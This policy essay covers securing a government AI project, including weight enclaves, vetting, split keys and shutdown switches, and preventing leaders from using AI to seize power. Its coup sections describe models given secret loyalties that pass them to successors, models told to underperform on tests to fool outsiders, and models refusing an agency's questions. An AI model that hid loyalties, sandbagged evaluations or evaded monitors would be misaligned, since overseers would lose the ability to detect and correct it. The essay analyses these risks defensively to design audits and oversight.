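Most discussions of AI security use a scale that ranks defences by the attackers they should stop. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
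| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A national AI project would have to plan for SL5, since it would probably be a top target for rival states' operations. RAND describes even an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. It also concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

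Companies do not publish their security levels. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave her personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* relays a report that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but if the report is right, gaining that access did not require a state's resources.

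The standards are still at an early stage. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a first draft of the agency's own work, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft's recommendations as basic.

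Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection may arrive before it is ready. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a US national programme to reach SL5. A state project would have some advantages over a company, such as access to government clearances and military-grade encryption equipment. But it could not move into existing data centres and secure them later, because the buildings and chips need protective features from the start.

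### Isolated networks

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting all the project's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside it, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", separate groups of computers each housed in a single building. Staff could run code in an enclave only after others had tested and cryptographically signed it, so a researcher could no longer change a line and immediately see how the model responds. Researchers could still experiment freely on the rest of the network, where computers have no direct access to the weights.

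Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 200 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the whole connection would need about 116 days to get them out, or 29 days for a compressed copy a quarter of the size, giving the defenders that long to notice.

That limit allows about 50,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A project with 100,000 agents would need a limit 100 times higher, which would let a thief take the full weights in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results or research plans. The monitors that read this reasoning would also have to run inside the enclave.

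The weights are still exposed while a chip is using them. Ideally, they would remain encrypted until they reached the AI chip, so that someone who controlled the rest of the computer could not read them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips do not fully provide this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for it, and commercial guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so the project would have to negotiate for them while the chips were still being designed.

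A spy could also tamper with equipment before delivery. The draft calls for X-ray and electrical inspection of critical parts, lists of approved manufacturers, and two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. These checks delay deliveries and leave fewer suppliers to choose from. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that containing a suspected breach also means losing computing time. If idle equipment cost €17 million a day, as in the earlier European example, managers would hesitate to disconnect it over an ambiguous alert.

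### Staff access

The SL5 draft would let only people with the highest of five clearances enter secure areas without an escort, and even they would need a second authorised person with them. Two people, at least one with the highest clearance, would have to approve operations on the weights. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes about five full-time staff, so a two-person post takes about ten.

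The rule works best when staff cannot choose their partners. If one in 200 cleared employees secretly worked for the same foreign service, about one random pairing in 40,000 would put two spies together. A spy who could arrange the rota would be much more likely to be paired with another.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can vet people well enough without government help. A state project could use official clearances, but in the United States these normally go only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers there are foreign. Excluding them would be a serious loss. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugee scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard.

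Protecting methods would intrude further into employees' lives. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require employees to report their relationships and submit publications for review. At level 5, they would add travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was costly and that the threat was real, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Researchers with other job offers might decline to join.

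### Compartments and the Manhattan Project spies

Compartments divide a project so that each person learns only what their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them the main way to protect methods, since a spy or careless employee can reveal only one part. At level 5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is awkward for AI research, where a new training method may depend on details of both the data and the chips. A coding assistant that can read every team's files might also undo the separation by revealing one team's methods to another.

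General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, compartmentalized information so strictly that most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know they were helping to make a bomb. He allowed much freer discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos because they had to combine their results to design the weapon.

The Soviet Union had at least three sources at Los Alamos. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, independently volunteered information, and the machinist David Greenglass supplied sketches of components. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb, perhaps a year or two earlier than it could have without the spies.

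All three had legitimate access to secrets at the laboratory. An AI project would probably also have a core group who need to understand most of the system, and compartments would give the least protection against a spy in that group, who could learn the most. A coalition could also repeat the mistake made with Fuchs, who arrived with the British delegation. The Americans relied on British vetting, which had given too little weight to his communist past. An Intelsat for AGI would need one vetting standard for all nine founders and a right to reject another country's nominees.

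Restricting what each group knew also hid dangers and slowed work. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know that storing too much uranium solution together could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist on telling them. Feynman also said that a group doing calculations for the bomb solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months once they knew the purpose. These are one man's recollections, and the group also improved its procedures, but they suggest that secrecy can make work slower and more dangerous.

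### How much delay security is worth

Suppose a project would reach its goal in 18 months and its rival in 24. Security measures that slow research by 10% would delay the project to 20 months and cut its lead from six months to four. If theft would erase the lead and the measures would certainly prevent it, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of theft without them exceeds one in three. If the measures slow research by 20%, the lead falls to six weeks and the chance of theft must exceed three in four.

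These thresholds consider only the lead. A rival could also run a stolen model without safeguards, which justifies accepting more delay.

The project can protect some assets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Level 2 adds little burden to daily work, level 3 begins to restrict it noticeably, and the top two levels change how the whole organisation operates. A project could reserve the strictest rules for weights and for the few methods that would stay valuable for years.

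### Half the computers outside the United States

All these measures leave the host government in physical control. To stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI, MacAskill's plan for Forethought distributes the computing power, shutdown switches and weights among the founders. The draft treaty distributes only the computing power, with half of it outside the United States.

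With half the computing capacity abroad, the partners would still have working computers if the United States seized its half. The strength of their position would depend on how they distributed theirs. If the eight other founders had equal shares, each would have about 6% of the total, an eighth of the American amount. Two foreign sites with 25% each would be a stronger counterweight, but the other partners would have to trust the two host countries. The treaty would allow the entire foreign half to be in one country.

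Dividing the computers among several sites also conflicts with the SL5 draft. Sites that train one model together repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. At 200 kilobytes a second, one two-terabyte update would take 116 days to send. Thiergart and colleagues would require couriers to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, and acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites exchange updates once a day.

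If that didn't work, each large run would have to stay at one site, so the project could not combine its American and foreign computers on its best model. The country hosting the run would also get the newest weights first. Alternating runs between American and foreign sites would share this advantage over time, though each government would want to host the run that produced AGI.

### Splitting the weights

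If technically feasible, MacAskill would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founders, so that decrypting the weights would require agreement from two thirds of them (six founders).

Cryptographers already know how to divide the key. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member has one point on that line. Two points determine a line, so any two members can calculate the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. A polynomial of degree five takes six points to determine. The project could give each of the nine founders one point on such a curve, so that any six could calculate the key.

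Any four founders could then block decryption by refusing, because the remaining five would be one short of the six required. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so together. The United States could not block it alone, and any six of its partners could decrypt the weights without American consent if they had the encrypted file. The United States might reject the arrangement for that reason.

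Splitting the key makes stored weights much harder to steal. If nine governments each held a complete copy and had an independent 10% chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 61%. With a split key, a thief would need six of the nine parts, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 16,000. The real risk would be higher, because one flaw in shared equipment could expose several parts at once.

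But a chip can use the weights only in decrypted form, so splitting does little to protect a model in constant use. The United States could seize the running machines and try to copy the weights from them. Chips designed to keep the weights encrypted everywhere off the chip would make copying harder. However, the United States, as host, would have unlimited time to attack the hardware and might also order Nvidia, an American company, to help.

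A newly trained model has the same weakness, because its weights first exist in usable form at the site where it was trained. Even if the United States failed to copy the weights, it could still have the staff, methods and computers to train a replacement. If the original training run took place at one American site, repeating it there might take no longer than it did the first time. The split is most useful for models in storage, such as one the founders have agreed not to deploy.

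### Shutdown switches for isolated data centres

A country that hosts a data centre can already cut off its electricity, so MacAskill's switches matter mainly because they would let leaders stop computers in other countries. He doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, and each of the nine leaders had a 2% chance a year of using the switch wrongly or losing control of it, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring three leaders to agree would nearly eliminate that risk, but it would also give a government planning a takeover more time.

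A switch that works from abroad needs a connection to the data centre, but Hastings-Woodhouse's plan isolates the data centre from such connections. Her plan relies on a duty officer on site, but a foreign leader could not count on the officer to obey, especially during an American takeover.

One solution is to station officers from every founding country at each site, with physical access to the power controls. The network could remain isolated because the officers would receive orders by telephone outside the secure area. But the host country could expel or arrest them, and posting them there would increase the number of people with access whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

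Engineers could instead install a line that carries signals only inward and connects only to the circuit breakers. Leaders could use it to cut the power from abroad, and nobody could use it to extract weights. However, hackers might use it for sabotage, and the host could disconnect the line or rewire the breakers just before it seized the site.

In a third design, the chips would run only while they had a recent permission signed by enough founders, perhaps renewed every 24 hours through a line that carries data only inward. Cutting the line would then stop the chips instead of blocking a shutdown order. But a failed connection or a political dispute could also halt the project, and the design depends on chips that the host can't modify. Staff would still need a local switch for emergencies, because a dangerous model could do serious harm before its permission expired.

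Combining expiring permissions with resident officers looks most promising. The officers could inspect the hardware for tampering, and the permissions would lapse if the host removed the officers. Neither measure could stop a government from using decrypted weights it had already copied to other computers. The partners would then depend on having enough computing power of their own.

### When secrecy blocks oversight

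Security rules can keep information from the people who are supposed to control the project. If compartments prevent anyone from seeing the whole system, a safety board may approve a model after seeing only part of the evidence. The project's managers usually decide what to classify, so they can hide a failed test or an abuse as easily as they can protect a training method. Overseers need their own security-cleared staff with access across compartments.

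Many useful facts reveal little about how to build or copy a model. The table lists some that the project could share with its board and member governments, and summarise for the public.

| Information | What it lets overseers check | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Size and dates of training runs | Whether the project kept to its limits | Round the figures, because exact ones may reveal gains in efficiency |
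| Test results and failures | How dangerous the model is | Withhold questions and answers that would help someone build a weapon |
| Model specification | Whose instructions the model should follow | Compare it with tests of how the model behaves |
| Security incidents | Whether someone stole or misused the model | Delay details of flaws until staff have repaired them |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the weights | Whether the approved model is the one in use | Have an independent inspector compute it on the machines |

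The fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from all the weights. In practice, any alteration to the weights changes the number, and nobody can recover the weights from it. A foreign government could therefore confirm that the model running in an American data centre was the one it had voted to approve. The fingerprint can't show how the model behaves, or whether another copy is running somewhere else.

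Large collections of the model's answers need more protection, because a rival could use them to train a model to imitate it. Auditors could read full transcripts on site and take away only their conclusions. The auditors should choose which transcripts to read, because managers could otherwise show them only harmless ones.

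## Preventing leaders from using the project to seize power

Security measures keep unauthorized people from using the model, but they do little to stop a president, minister or project director who already has access from using it to take or keep power.

Leaders trying to seize power have so far depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders disobeyed orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that their disobedience probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

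*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen once AI can replace those people. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The danger would begin before an army had replaced all its soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

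Leaders also cannot use every legal power to the full because they have too few civil servants. Suppose a president wants to search the tax records of 100,000 opponents for possible offences, and each search takes an investigator a week. The searches would occupy about 2,000 investigators for a year, and any of them could tell a journalist. AI agents could do the same work on the orders of a handful of people.

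A central project adds to the danger of leaders seizing power because the army and ministries would probably all depend on its model, with no domestic competitor able to check it.

### Three routes to power

A leader may openly insist that AI systems obey them. A president who is also commander-in-chief has a reasonable argument for this, especially during a war. If the systems then replaced officers and officials, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

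Someone could instead give a model a secret loyalty to one person. Davidson and colleagues think the project's leaders are best placed to do this. A director could order research AIs that obey only the director to build the loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successor. By the time the army bought a system, the tampering might be several model generations old. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment, but the deception is basic and takes a lot of technical work. Colleagues at a company today would probably notice someone trying to insert a secret loyalty.

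The third route is exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's. A small group could use it to plan a political takeover, hack the army's robots or secretly build weapons. If the model were also secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

| Route | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A model specification that puts the law first, and military command divided among many people |
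| Secret loyalty | Audits of training, separate teams for each stage of development, and several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Logged use by senior officials, and access for the legislature, courts and opposition |

### Two scenarios

Davidson and colleagues imagine an American project in 2030 under a director with very broad authority. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he has these systems make every future model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because their tools are far behind the project's. The military deploys drones and communication networks built with these models. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

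A coalition could fail in a similar way. Suppose nine countries share a model under a treaty like that of Intelsat for AGI, and have voted for a specification that forbids the model from favouring any country. The AI agents preparing the training data answer to the project's director, an ally of the host country's president, and they give the model a secret loyalty to that president. Each member adapts the model for its own ministries and armed forces. Two years later the president refuses to leave office. The host's military systems obey him, while AI advisers in the eight partner governments warn against using the shutdown switches. The partners could have voted down an open demand for loyalty, but the secret loyalty reached all nine governments through the shared model.

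### Rules in the model specification

Developers train a model to follow its specification, so the specification needs to state whose instructions take priority. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. The robots would then follow some illegal orders. A government project's specification should put the constitution and the law above any official's instructions.

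Requiring the model to obey the law would still leave gaps. Making the next model loyal to the director may not be a crime, so the specification must explicitly forbid it, along with helping anyone get around the project's security. It should also forbid using the model for the political gain of a person or party. More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

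The project would give the full specification for high-stakes uses to several independent groups, publish a redacted version and report how well the model follows it. Redaction makes abuse possible, because a secret annex could give priority to the president's orders. Legislators from every major party should therefore see all versions, including those for intelligence agencies.

Even a model with good rules may fail to detect that it is helping with a coup. For example, a request to find flaws in an army's network could come from someone who plans to repair the network or someone who plans to attack it. A plotter could also divide a plan into hundreds of tasks that each look harmless. The project therefore needs records that let reviewers examine many sessions together, as well as a model that refuses requests that are obviously part of a coup.

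### Logged use by senior officials

AI companies often let employees use versions of a model with few safety restrictions. A director or head of state might demand the same access without monitoring, citing productivity or national security. Davidson and colleagues suggest making such models available only through a system that logs and monitors every request, requiring several people's permission to use them, or not training them at all.

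These rules should apply to everyone, however senior. Reviewers also need to know each user's job to judge whether a request is suspicious. For example, it is normal for a military security officer to ask about weaknesses in the army's drones, but the same request from the president's campaign adviser would be alarming.

Forethought proposes that the United States log all government use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. Alerts that went only to the president's staff would not expose misuse by the president. AI suppliers can't be relied on to do this monitoring, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

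### Audits of training

An audit for secret loyalties looks for hidden aims in a model that behaves well. Asking the model questions is not enough, since someone may have trained it to pass. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced the data and that code's change history. They may then notice a suspicious step in the model's development that no test of the finished model would reveal.

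Auditors have to start with the models that do the project's own AI research. If they wait until the army buys a system, the models that built it may already be disloyal and may have put great effort into helping it pass the tests. Different human teams should also control different stages of training, even after AI can do all the work, so that no one person can direct the whole process.

A project can test how well its auditors detect secret loyalties by having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, plant them in test models. If the auditors found all 20 planted loyalties, the project could be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. A real plotter with better AI might hide a loyalty more skilfully.

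An audit that misses some secret loyalties is still useful. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models had a secret loyalty and auditors caught 80% of them without any false alarms. Ten disloyal models would pass along with 950 loyal ones, so the chance that a model was disloyal would fall from 5% before the audit to about 1% if it passed. That risk may be acceptable for a model that answers questions about pensions, but it is far too high for one that commands an army.

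### Several suppliers for critical systems

If different projects supply the army's AI, one disloyal supplier controls only part of it. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. There is about a 14% chance that at least one is compromised, but only a 0.7% chance that two or more are. The army is therefore more likely to have some disloyal systems than with a single supplier, but much less likely to have mostly disloyal ones.

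The suppliers must be independent in practice. If three manufacturers all use one project's model to design their robots, the robots could share the same secret loyalty or software flaw. This is a serious problem for a single national project, because by design it leaves no equally capable second source of AI. The government could check its systems with foreign or older models, but those might miss what the newest model had hidden.

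Davidson and colleagues would also divide command so that no individual controls enough autonomous weapons for a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each command a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. These arrangements slow the army down, which is a disadvantage if an enemy has no such rules. The weapons should also have a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

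### Access for legislators, judges and the opposition

Legislators who rely on last year's AI model may not understand what a president is doing with this year's. Letting them use the same model as the president for strategic advice would let them spot a plan to weaken the courts or exploit an emergency law. But giving them access to all of the project's capabilities would be dangerous, so Davidson and colleagues propose setting access separately for each capability.

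| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, otherwise many people, including all political parties |
| Hacking | First, people defending critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | The project's employees and its auditors |
| Weapons design | A restricted group that several government bodies oversee |

Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each user had an independent 0.1% chance a year of leaking something important, expanding access from 20 people to 500 would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 39%. The harm would depend on what leaked. Legislators could use the model on the project's computers without having access to its weights, so a leak from them would usually reveal conversations with the model rather than the weights themselves.

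Monitoring could let the government read an opposition leader's questions about winning an election, so the legislature should control its own logs. The founding law should also guarantee the legislature enough computing power, because an opposition party limited to ten questions a day could do little with its access. Forethought also recommends training lawmakers and judges and bringing in technical experts to help them.

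### Advice for a single centralised project

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, they recommend all the safeguards above and further limits on the project itself:

- Prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation, and license several organisations to adapt the models and sell access.
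- Put the project under several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries.
- Write formal rules that require the AI to follow the law, forbid its use for personal or party gain and guarantee that several groups share its best capabilities.
- Divide authority among the senior officials. The legislature could approve appointments and removals, and especially risky decisions could need the consent of several officials or of the legislature itself.

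Licensing spreads commercial power but protects less well against secret loyalties, since every licensee would start from the same base model. The advice on removals would also be hard to follow in the United States. The Supreme Court struck down a requirement for Senate consent to remove a postmaster in 1926, and its 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials. Congress could more safely insist on approving appointments and the project's budget.

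A government would probably design such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. Forethought therefore wants a template written in advance. It would include boards that represent several groups, compulsory external audits, oversight that works with classified material, and an expiry date. It would also guarantee access so that no single company could control the whole system.

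### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use only AI agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It calls an agent that obeys its boss regardless of the law an "AI henchman".

One argument is that punishment after the event restrains officials but would not restrain an AI agent acting in their place. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person and the government in some American states has near-total immunity from such suits.

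The law-following AI proposal would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. A government would have to show that an agent reliably follows the law before using it in a sensitive job. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting courts cancel orders from henchmen, and designing government chips that run only certified agents. At a 2025 workshop on the idea, few participants disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter government AI less than they deter human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

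#### Disputed law

An AI agent could decide for itself what the law requires, but it might reach a conclusion no judge would accept. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore the possibility of hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since neither makes an act legal.

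American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the AI had to accept them, a president planning an illegal act could first order a legal opinion approving it. If the AI could reject them, its developers' view of the law might override that of an elected president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require that the AI be able to reject these interpretations.

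One workable compromise would be to require more legal certainty for actions that are harder to reverse. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would allow an order. It could change a benefit payment, which the government can correct later, but refer an order to detain protesters to a judge. The judge would then have unusual power, because one ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once. To limit that power, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

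#### Emergencies

Emergency laws can make detention, censorship or curfews legal for a time, so an agent that followed the law would help carry them out. A leader might even manufacture the emergency. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who uses AI to attack the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and then invokes emergency powers.

The specification could require the agent to confirm an emergency with the legislature or a court within a few days. It could also list acts the agent must refuse in any emergency, such as arresting legislators or cancelling an election. These limits would sometimes obstruct an honest government. During an invasion, for example, the legislature might be unable to meet and an election might be unsafe to hold. People could still carry out such measures themselves, but leaders would again have to persuade them to do so.

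#### A government that changes the law

A ruling party can abolish term limits, weaken the courts and ban its opponents by passing laws. An AI that followed the law would then help the party do things the AI would have refused to help with under the old laws. The workshop report lists legitimacy as a main advantage of having an AI follow the law rather than some other standard, because elected representatives enact the law, but this advantage is lost once elections are no longer free.

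A project could require a two-thirds vote to change the constitutional limits in its specification, and a year's delay before any change took effect. The delay would give voters and courts time to respond. But a future majority with good reasons for reform would face the same obstacles, and the original drafters would keep some power over people who never elected them. Forethought mentions a more modest rule that AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but acknowledges that this is hard to assess.

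AI agents that obey strictly could also make ordinary laws oppressive. Legislators often pass rules without expecting officials to enforce them in every case. If AI agents enforced every minor regulation, a government could make almost anyone's life difficult without breaking the law.

### How firm a company's limits are

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is the best evidence so far of what happens when a supplier tries to limit how the government uses its AI. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Fortune (2026).

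Anthropic sued over both designations, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them. She found that the government had wanted to retaliate against Anthropic for its criticism, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could restrict military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon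 feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and did not require proof of bad intent, which the dissenting judge would have required. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

By the same reasoning, the Pentagon might exclude a model because its developer had trained it to refuse unlawful orders. A law requiring those refusals would make such an exclusion much harder. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts would be fairly firm, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But it can punish the supplier and hire another, at least while suppliers compete. A state that owned the project would not need to punish or replace a supplier.

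EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that Congress has left people's privacy dependent on "the whims of private companies". There is also a democratic objection to letting a company's managers decide how an elected government may use its army. Legislation would answer both complaints, but little exists. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI. Congress could add some through the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year.

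### Signs that a safeguard is failing

A determined president might ignore a statute too. Davidson and colleagues reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that openly removing a well-established safeguard would alert other powerful people. This is a good reason to set up safeguards early, while the project still depends on human staff who could resist. That deterrent offers less protection once one person controls both the best model and an automated army. At that point the useful safeguards are those that other people physically control, such as separate computers or parts of a split decryption key.

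Overseers should therefore look for small changes long before a coup is possible. These are examples of what they might see.

| Safeguard | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Model specification | A secret version appears, or the model refuses one official's requests less often than other people's |
| Logged use | A senior office gets an exemption, or computing use exceeds what the logs explain |
| Audits of training | Auditors lose access to code or miss loyalties that the red team planted |
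| Several suppliers | Supposedly separate systems turn out to use the same base model |
| Shared access | The delay before legislators receive a new model grows from weeks to months |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Staff retrain a model soon after it refuses a leader's order |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, staff may retrain a model because it mistakenly refused a lawful order. Before retraining the model, the project should have to show the order, the refusal and the proposed change to people outside the executive.

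The founding law should also specify what happens when warning signs appear. If a data centre's meters showed 100 units of computing but the logged work accounted for only 94, the law could give the project two days to explain the difference. If it didn't, the officials responsible would lose their access until a legislative committee restored it. A leader could refuse to comply, but other officials would then have a clear violation to act on while the project still needed their cooperation.

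## Giving legislators, auditors and staff the means to check the project

An overseer needs information, expertise, independence from the project's leaders and the power to act. If any one of these is missing, the others may be useless, and a leader who hides part of the project's work has little to fear. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, has a legal right to documents but cannot halt work while it waits for them.

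The table compares five possible overseers of an American project.

| Overseer | Information | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress | What agencies tell it or it can demand | Small staff | Voters choose its members separately from the president | Controls money and can change the law |
| Inspector general | Broad access within one department | Auditors and investigators | The president can dismiss the holder | Reports and subpoenas |
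| Government Accountability Office | Broad, but weak on intelligence work | Auditors and some technologists | Works for Congress | Reports |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on AI | The developer chooses it and may pay it | Publishes findings |
| Project staff | First-hand | Strong on AI | The employer can dismiss them | Raise an alarm or halt a run |

### Congress and the Manhattan Project

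Congress provided about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, though most members did not know it existed. The War Department hid the money inside larger requests for military production. By early 1944 the sums were too big to hide from everyone, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the project in February and a few senators in June. They got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

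Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in war spending, and in 1943 it began asking about the huge site at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Congress was independent and controlled the budget, but it could not use either advantage without information. Spending on an AI project would be harder to hide. A training run costing $1 trillion, the figure MacAskill expects, would equal about a seventh of what the US government spends in a year. But members of Congress could know exactly what a model cost without knowing what it could do or whose instructions it followed.

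### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each house of Congress, no more than five of them from the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities, so members did not have to guess which questions to ask. The committee could also hire its own experts, issue subpoenas and, unlike other joint committees, send bills to both houses. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about its atomic work as well.

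The committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, and often used that power to push the programme forward. In 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, lobbied Truman to go ahead, which Truman did in January 1950. Members also supported Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the development of the Navy's nuclear submarines, and pressed the Commission to build power reactors faster.

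Critics complained that the committee had become an advocate of the industry it oversaw. Several members represented states with atomic laboratories or plants, and all had spent years on a subject that few colleagues could discuss with them. Secrecy made this worse, because members of Congress outside the committee who doubted its advice could not see the evidence. In 1974 Congress split the Commission so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. It abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

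### A committee for an AI project

A committee for an AI project would need the same right to information, with a list of events that officials must report within a day or two. The list could include a new large training run, a model reaching a tripwire capability, a refusal by the safety board, a change to a secret version of the model specification and any exemption from logging.

The law should also stop the president from restricting briefings to a few legislators. The congressional intelligence committees have a similar right to information today, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action. Leaders can do little with a briefing they cannot discuss with their staff or colleagues. An AI statute could require officials to brief the whole committee and several of its technical staff.

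Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch grants those clearances. An administration could leave the committee's best engineers waiting for months. The law could set a 60-day deadline for decisions and require written reasons for a refusal.

Checking the project need not take many specialists. If it produced 12 safety cases a year, and three people needed four weeks to examine each, the work would occupy about three full-time staff. Congress would still have to match AI companies' pay to hire them. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Forethought suggests re-establishing it.

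Limiting members' terms to six years and excluding legislators whose districts contain the project's main sites would make it harder for the committee to become an advocate for the project. A second committee, such as the one responsible for the courts and civil liberties, could examine abuses of power. The first committee would then not be the only one with access to secret evidence, but more people would be able to leak it.

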